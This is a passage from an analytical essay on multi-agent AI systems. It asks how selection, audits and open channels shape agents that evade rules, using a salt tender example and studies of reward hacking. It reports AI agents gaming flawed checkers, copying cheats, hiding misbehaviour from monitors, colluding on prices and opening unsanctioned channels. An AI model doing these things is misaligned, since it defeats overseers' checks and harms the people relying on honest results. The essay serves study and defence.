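| Delayed or aggregated data | Slows the detection of undercutting | Little effect | Reduces it, but weakly among few firms | Data less useful for honest planning |
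| Different models | Uncertain | Reduces it partly | No effect | More testing, possibly weaker agents |

No row deals with all three harms, so the city has to combine several restrictions. Its invitation goes out at 06:00 on Monday and requires delivery by 06:00 on Wednesday. Until noon on Monday, suppliers' agents may send questions to the buying agent, which sends each answer to all three without saying who asked. The suppliers then submit sealed bids on the three-field form, which has an optional fourth field for public facts such as road closures. The platform offers no channel between suppliers. B attaches an auditor's certificate that it has at least 512 tonnes.

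The form cannot show that all three forecasts of the season's demand rest on one source, so the city asks each agent to name the data behind its forecast and counts forecasts from the same source as one. It also gets a separate estimate based on its own past consumption, which is better protection than asking a fourth agent that may run on the same model.

After the award, the buying agent deletes the stock information and keeps only a record of whether each supplier delivered on time. Aggregating the bids before publication would hide little with only three suppliers, which is also below the old American minimum of five contributors. The city therefore publishes individual bids only after the winter, if the law allows it to wait. Some information still gets out, because a supplier that loses its usual district can suspect undercutting without seeing any bids.

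Inviting suppliers from the neighbouring region would make a cartel harder to sustain than any further limit on messages among the present three would. The city cannot block channels outside its platform, such as pricing software that all three suppliers bought from the same company. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whose speech Morrison Foerster summarises, advised firms to "know what data go in, where the outputs go". The city can make this a condition of the tender by requiring each supplier to state which pricing software it uses and whose data that software receives, and to confirm that it prepared its bid independently.

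## How selection favours agents that evade the limits

The city can make suppliers declare their pricing software, but each supplier still chooses its bidding agent by how much the agent earns. Limits on exchange often reduce what an agent can achieve, as Xu and colleagues' message contracts did in their harder test. An agent that obtains or passes on forbidden information will therefore tend to score higher than agents that obey the limits. Anyone who selects agents by score alone will then keep and copy the agent that evaded them.

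Selection can favour agents that evade the limits without anyone intending it, since an agent may have picked up the habit by accident. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove this for a simple model in *Alignment by Socialization*. Each copy of an agent either completes its task or obeys a rule that prevents it from doing so, and only copies whose choice the environment rewards have successors. If the environment rewards only completed tasks, a population grows fastest when all its copies always choose the task. What the designers wanted the agent to value makes no difference, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

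Selection no longer favours agents that evade a limit if the limit doesn't make agents perform worse. For example, Fu and Fu's program did not lower task completion when users approved its requests.

Researchers have hardly tested directly whether selection favours agents that evade limits on information exchange. Most of the evidence concerns agents that cheat on tests, where breaking a rule also raises the score.

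### Three rounds of copying

Suppose supplier A's developer tries 1,000 versions of a bidding agent in simulated tenders, and 50 of them evade the limits on information exchange. Scores follow a normal distribution, and evasion adds one standard deviation to an agent's score. The developer keeps the 100 best versions and replaces the rest with copies of them. Each copy evades or obeys the limits as its original did, and the rest of its score is random.

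In the first round, an honest version has an 8.6% chance of reaching the top 100 and an evader has a 35.8% chance. The developer therefore keeps about 82 honest versions and 18 evaders. After copying, the next round starts with 180 evaders among the 1,000 versions.

| Round | Evaders among the 1,000 | Evaders among the 100 kept | Share of winning evaders an audit must catch to stop their growth |
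|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 18 | 76% |
| 2 | 180 | 52 | 79% |
| 3 | 520 | 88 | 85% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of evaders to honest agents by s_e/s_h, where s_e is an evader's chance of being among the winners and s_h is an honest agent's. This factor is 4.1 in the first round and 6.7 in the third. It rises because more evaders compete each round, which raises the score needed to win, and fewer honest agents are lucky enough to reach it. The average score also rises by about 0.8 standard deviations over the three rounds, which the developer could easily mistake for progress.

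Suppose the developer audits the 100 winners each round, discards the evaders it catches and copies the rest. To hold the evaders' share at 5% in the first round, it must catch between 13 and 14 of the 18, or about three quarters. In general, an audit stops the evaders' share from growing if it catches at least 1 − s_h/s_e of the winning evaders. The share it must catch increases with each round, so it is better to audit early.

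The threshold also depends on how strict the selection is and how much evasion helps. If the developer keeps the best half instead of the best tenth, catching 42% is enough in the first round. If the developer keeps the best tenth, the threshold is 55% when evasion adds only half a standard deviation and 90% when it adds two.

### Selection by training, by developers and by users

Training selects behaviours within a single model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This can happen many times before anyone reads a transcript.

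Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four small open models on hard programming problems using a scorer with known flaws. They used a stricter check, kept out of training, to measure how many problems the models really solved. When the instructions described the flaws, the models passed the scorer more and more often, while their rate of genuine solutions stayed near zero. Instructions that forbade exploiting the flaws delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. Cheating also emerged when the models' only information about the scorer came from documents in their earlier training.

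Developers compare versions, instructions and teams of finished agents, and keep what performs best. They can read the agents' records before choosing and may notice evasion, but they may also leave the choice to another agent. Hu and colleagues found that an agent that assigns tasks can favour agents that cheat, even if it does not cheat.

A selection rule can also change agents' behaviour before any selection takes place. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. The instructions forbade writing code to pass this test, but an honest agent could submit correct code that failed it or report the fault. Thirty of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when the instructions left this sentence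 out.

Users select agents by buying them and by copying the choices of people who do well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models and told it to act selfishly or for the common good. In one of the games, each agent either kept one unit of money or paid it into a fund, which was doubled and divided equally among the group. Each agent ended up with 2 units if everyone paid and 1 if nobody did. But an agent got back only half a unit from its own payment in a group of 4, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

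The users could compare their earnings and setups, but not their agents' strategies, and they tended to copy whoever earned more. In larger groups, selfish agents came to dominate and everyone did badly. Willis and colleagues present this as the direction in which such copying pushes a population, not as a forecast. A user whose agent evades a limit on exchange is in a similar position, keeping the gain while the harm falls mostly on others.

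Users also may not have to ask for evasion. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people requested more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal than when they had to say exactly what it should do. A supplier, for example, can tell its agent to maximise profit without mentioning the other suppliers.

### Why audits can favour agents that are harder to catch

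An audit removes the evaders it detects and leaves the others to multiply. Suppose half of the 50 evaders in the bidding example are conspicuous and half are inconspicuous. An audit has a 90% chance of catching each conspicuous evader and a 30% chance of catching each inconspicuous one. About nine of each kind reach the top 100. The audit catches about eight of the conspicuous evaders and three of the inconspicuous ones, leaving one conspicuous evader and six inconspicuous ones.

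In the next round, the audit catches ten evaders, compared with eleven in the first. But the evaders' share has grown from 5% to 8% and then to 19%, and nearly all of them are now inconspicuous. A developer who counts detected breaches would wrongly conclude that the problem is stable.

No agent in this example has learned to hide, but training can also teach agents to do so. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Brennan and colleagues cite, strong training pressure against misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning led the model to conceal the misbehaviour rather than stop.

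Choosing the models that break rules least often may still leave breaches that a reviewer would miss. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants under an environmental rule that made the permitted suppliers much more expensive. In 4% of violations, the agent's stated reasons never mentioned the rule, so a reviewer reading them would have seen no sign of a breach. This share was highest for Mistral Small (7.4%) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (6.6%), which were among the four most compliant models, but only 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick, which was also among the most compliant.

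As a safeguard, the developer can keep a second, stricter check that is never used to select agents, like the one Hu and colleagues kept out of training. If this check finds many more breaches than the ordinary audit, agents that evade the limits without being noticed are probably accumulating. The developer should then change the limits or the scoring. Merely discarding the agents that failed the stricter check would begin to select for evaders that can pass that check as well.

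### Rewarding people for what can be measured

Employers face a similar problem with people. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task increases effort on it, partly by drawing effort away from the others. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. By the same reasoning, it may be better to select agents less harshly on task scores when compliance is hard to observe, such as by keeping the best half instead of the best tenth in the bidding example.

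Holmström and Milgrom used teachers as one of their examples, and Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt later looked for cheating by teachers under pressure over test scores. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), they searched Chicago school records for classes with suspicious answer patterns and sudden gains that later disappeared. They estimated that teachers or other staff cheated in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

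The teachers were responding to incentives, whereas the bidding agents never change their behaviour, only their numbers change. Both effects can occur with AI agents. A model may react to what it reads about the scoring, as Vaid's agents did, and a developer may then copy the version that reacted most.

As a remedy, the Chicago authorities also retested some classes under supervision, as Jacob and Levitt describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003). Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes. They held up in classes whose earlier gains had looked genuine, which shows that the retest did not penalise good teaching.

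### A swarm that cheated and objected

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had planned to study how a large group of agents collaborates, not cheating. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the group consisted of 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task was to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved problems, in a formal language that a program could check.

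The agents could post on a public board, send each other direct messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions said that proofs had to be genuine and that the organisers would detect any attempt to get around the check and give it no credit. The agents could also complain to the organisers, but nobody read the complaints during the run.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15, the group had properly solved 37 of the conjectures. One agent then found a flaw in the checking program, and within 27 minutes the system had accepted false solutions to the other 34. Agents that opened the library to study good proofs found the false ones there and learned to produce more. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the system permanently closed each problem to other agents once it had accepted an answer.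 Once it had accepted a false proof, honest agents could therefore no longer earn credit for that problem.

The agents responded in four ways:

- 9% exploited the flaw despite their instructions.
- 5% hesitated or refused at first and later joined in.
- 24% refused and objected. They examined the false proofs, warned others, complained to the organisers, stopped work in protest or proposed repairs to the checking program.
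- 62% never noticed and kept working on real proofs until no problems were left.

The technology site tbreak reports that all the agents had the same model and core instructions, and differed mainly in the mathematical speciality the researchers gave them. A single test of this model would therefore have been little help in predicting how any one of the 100 agents would behave.

The 5% of agents that switched to cheating show how selection pressure can act within a single run. Some saw that false proofs had been accepted and concluded that the threatened penalty was a bluff. Others saw cheating agents take problem after problem with a fraction of the effort, while their own honest work earned nothing. They resembled Vaid's agents, which cheated more often once they knew what the system would accept.

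The run did not include any selection between agents, but a developer who kept the ten highest scorers would probably have kept mostly cheats. The 14 agents that cheated received credit for at least 34 of the 71 problems, or about 2.4 each, while the other 86 solved at most 37, or about 0.4 each. Keeping only the top ten would also have removed many of the objectors, some of which had stopped solving problems to raise the alarm.

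Because the underlying model was the same for every agent, a developer would mainly have been copying instructions and notes. The agent that discovered the flaw had recorded it in its memory for use in later runs, according to The Next Web. Such notes might not have spread the habit. Vaid found that, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents without this experience. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

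tbreak also reports that the split between cheats and objectors recurred in independent runs. This makes it less likely that the result was a fluke, though the exact percentages may be specific to this group and task.

### Whether to keep channels open

Paglieri and colleagues oppose closing the channels that the cheating spread through. According to The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones, and that operators should instead provide channels that are attractive and easy to monitor. They also point out that the objectors used the same library and messages to discover the fraud and warn others. Closing these channels would also have removed the means of objecting.

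Two other events in 2026 make the first part of this argument plausible. In July, according to Brennan and colleagues, OpenAI agents confined to separate environments for a security test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into another company's systems. In June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the web. Clark says they used the wiki to share answers and methods. Both cases show that agents may create channels nobody gave them. Neither shows that official channels would have prevented this, and the agents in the DeepMind study cheated even though they had such channels.

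The opposing view is that open channels let one agent's cheating spread to the others, and the experimental evidence for this is strong. In Vaid's teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Hu and colleagues found that the effect varies greatly between models. After seeing ten submissions from an agent trained to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 used the same kind of cheat in 85% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%. Claude Opus 5 did so in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

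The DeepMind study cannot settle this dispute, because none of the published accounts mentions a comparison with closed channels. We do not know how many of the 100 agents would have found the flaw by themselves. The 62% that never noticed it would presumably have had more time for honest work if the false proofs had not spread. But the agent that found the flaw might have claimed all 34 problems alone, and perhaps nobody would have complained. Researchers could test this by running several groups of the same agents on the same problems, some without the library, some without messages and some with neither, and comparing how much each group cheated, how soon anyone reported it and whether the agents created their own channels.

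Until someone does this, Vaid's experiments are the best guide to which channels to open, because they separate the spread of solutions from the spread of warnings. When one of six teammates had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents copied the cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 30% without warnings and 12% with them.

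After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet ruled on the teammate's cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted the cheat. Vaid suggests that this effect of timing is one reason the DeepMind objectors failed. A warning in the team chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84, while one in the shared record, next to the honest agent's code, had almost no effect.

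These results support keeping a warning channel open from the start and publishing solutions to a library only after a more thorough check. Vaid recommends hidden tests for that check. Labelling a cheat as rejected is not enough, because about a third of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they could see.

Most of Vaid's results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, working on programming problems with a faulty test. The effect also depended on the problem. In the large networks, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on another.

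The dispute also involves two kinds of channel that an operator can treat separately, since an agent can complain to the organisers without being able to talk to its rivals. In the salt tender, the city can keep the suppliers' agents apart and still let each of them report an improper approach. But agents can report only what they can see, and the DeepMind objectors discovered the fraud because the library was open to them. An operator that closes the library therefore needs someone else to inspect the solutions, such as a few auditing agents that get no reward for solving the problems.

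### Scoring compliance

The most direct remedy is to include compliance in the score. A penalty that only cancels the average gain from evasion is not enough when only the best agents survive. Suppose an audit catches a quarter of the evaders in the bidding example and deducts four standard deviations from their scores. Evaders now score the same on average as honest agents, but their share still grows from 5% to about 14% in one round, because the three quarters that escape the audit keep their full advantage and win most of the places that go to evaders.

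A fixed penalty also deters less as the stakes rise. If an agent loses 10 points for a breach, the penalty outweighs a contract worth 5 points but not one worth 500. Brennan and colleagues show that an agent with fixed weights for task and rule will almost certainly choose the task once it is valuable enough, even where people would never approve. For the most serious breaches, it is therefore safer to disqualify the agent, whatever its score. The drawback is that a fixed prohibition cannot adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong.

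Agents also need to know which instruction takes priority. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents faced tests that contradicted the specification of the program they were writing, and many wrote code to satisfy the tests. With one added sentence clarifying which took priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes. Some apparent evasion is thus a misunderstanding, which an operator can resolve with less effort than running audits.

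Hu and colleagues found that fewer cheats got through when the programming agent or a separate agent reviewed the code, but the separate reviewer sometimes rejected genuine solutions. Such mistakes lower honest agents' scores, which works against the purpose of the review.

### Random audits

Random audits take less work because they check only some of the agents. With people, a severe penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught. Selection limits how severe the penalty can be, because the worst an operator can do to an agent is discard it. An audit that catches one evader in five therefore removes only a fifth of them, while the bidding example requires removing three quarters.

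The operator can do better by discarding all copies of an agent when it catches one. If there are ten copies and each has a 20% chance of being caught, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But this also increases the harm from false alarms. If each honest copy has a 1% chance of being wrongly accused, the operator would discard all ten copies of an honest agent nearly 10% of the time, so it should confirm a breach before acting on it.

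Brennan and colleagues' model gives another reason to treat copies as a group. Suppose the environment rewards breaking a rule in 80% of rounds and observing it in the other 20%. If each copy faces a separate draw, the population grows fastest when every copy always breaks the rule. If all copies face the same draw, a population that always breaks the rule dies out the first time that observing it is rewarded, after five rounds on average. The population then grows fastest when 20% of the copies observe the rule. Even shared enforcement therefore produces full compliance only if breaking the rule is never rewarded.

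Announcing weak audits can make language models less compliant. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the cheapest permitted supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest forbidden one. When told only that they must use a permitted supplier, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the models were also told that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash complied in only 34% of cases and Gemma 4 in 48%. These two apparently treated the fine as a price. Five models still complied every time, and Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when audits were likely and the fine was large.

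News of actual enforcement had a stronger effect. With a more neutrally worded rule and weak audits, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when it was told in its instructions that another company had been fined, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from about 25 trials, but the changes are far too large to be chance. Vaid found a smaller effect of the same kind. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the shared record included one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent. An operator should therefore publicise the breaches it has punished and avoid quoting low odds of detection.

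### Limits loose enough for honest success

An operator can also reduce the advantage of evasion by loosening the limits. If this cuts the advantage from one standard deviation to half a standard deviation, the audit in the bidding example has to catch 55% of winning evaders instead of 76%. Looser limits allow some extra leakage, but more agents will keep to them.

Loosening a limit matters most when the limit makes the task impossible. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that broke limits only after repeatedly failing to find a permitted way to finish an urgent task. When the task was not urgent, they openly refused once they found no permitted way to finish. Cahyono's agents almost entirely stopped approving unverified work once their messages could hold the records that the rules required. Seeing honest teammates fail can also encourage agents to cheat.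 Of Vaid's agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

The DeepMind task had this problem too, because some of the conjectures were unsolved and the system gave no credit for reporting that a problem was too hard. An operator can correct this by giving partial credit for a justified refusal. In the salt tender, an agent that lacks a fact should be able to request it without losing the contract because of the wait.

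### Rewards for reporting

Reporting usually takes time that an agent could have spent on its task, so selecting agents by task score alone favours those that don't report. About a quarter of the DeepMind agents objected without any reward, but operators cannot rely on this. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* finds that how often agents report misconduct varies widely between model families. A reward for reporting would need to be worth at least as many points as the agent loses by doing so.

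Rewards for reporting breaches must not encourage false accusations. Suppose an agent loses 1 point of work by making a report, and the operator awards it 10 points if the breach is confirmed but deducts 5 if the accusation is false. If v is the probability that the accusation is true, the agent can expect to gain from reporting when 10v − 5(1 − v) > 1, or when v exceeds 40%. A larger deduction would prevent more false reports but would also deter agents with reasonable suspicions. The operator should also refuse the reward to agents that provoked the breach they report.

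When the agents belong to different firms, the reward for reporting has to reach the principal as well. If B's agent offers A's agent the northern district, supplier A gains from the deal, so it has little reason to keep an agent that reports it. Competition authorities deal with this by granting immunity to the first cartel member to confess, so that each member has to worry that another will confess first. The city could also guarantee a supplier that reports a confirmed approach a large enough share of the next season's orders to earn it more than the cartel would have.

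Someone also has to read the reports and be able to act on them. The DeepMind agents' complaints went unread until the run was over, and the agents could not dispute a false proof or remove it from the library. Paglieri and colleagues recommend letting agents do both, along with penalties that increase with repeated offences. Rival agents might misuse these powers to remove one another's honest work, so an operator would do better to let a report suspend a solution briefly and leave the final decision to someone who is not competing for the credit.
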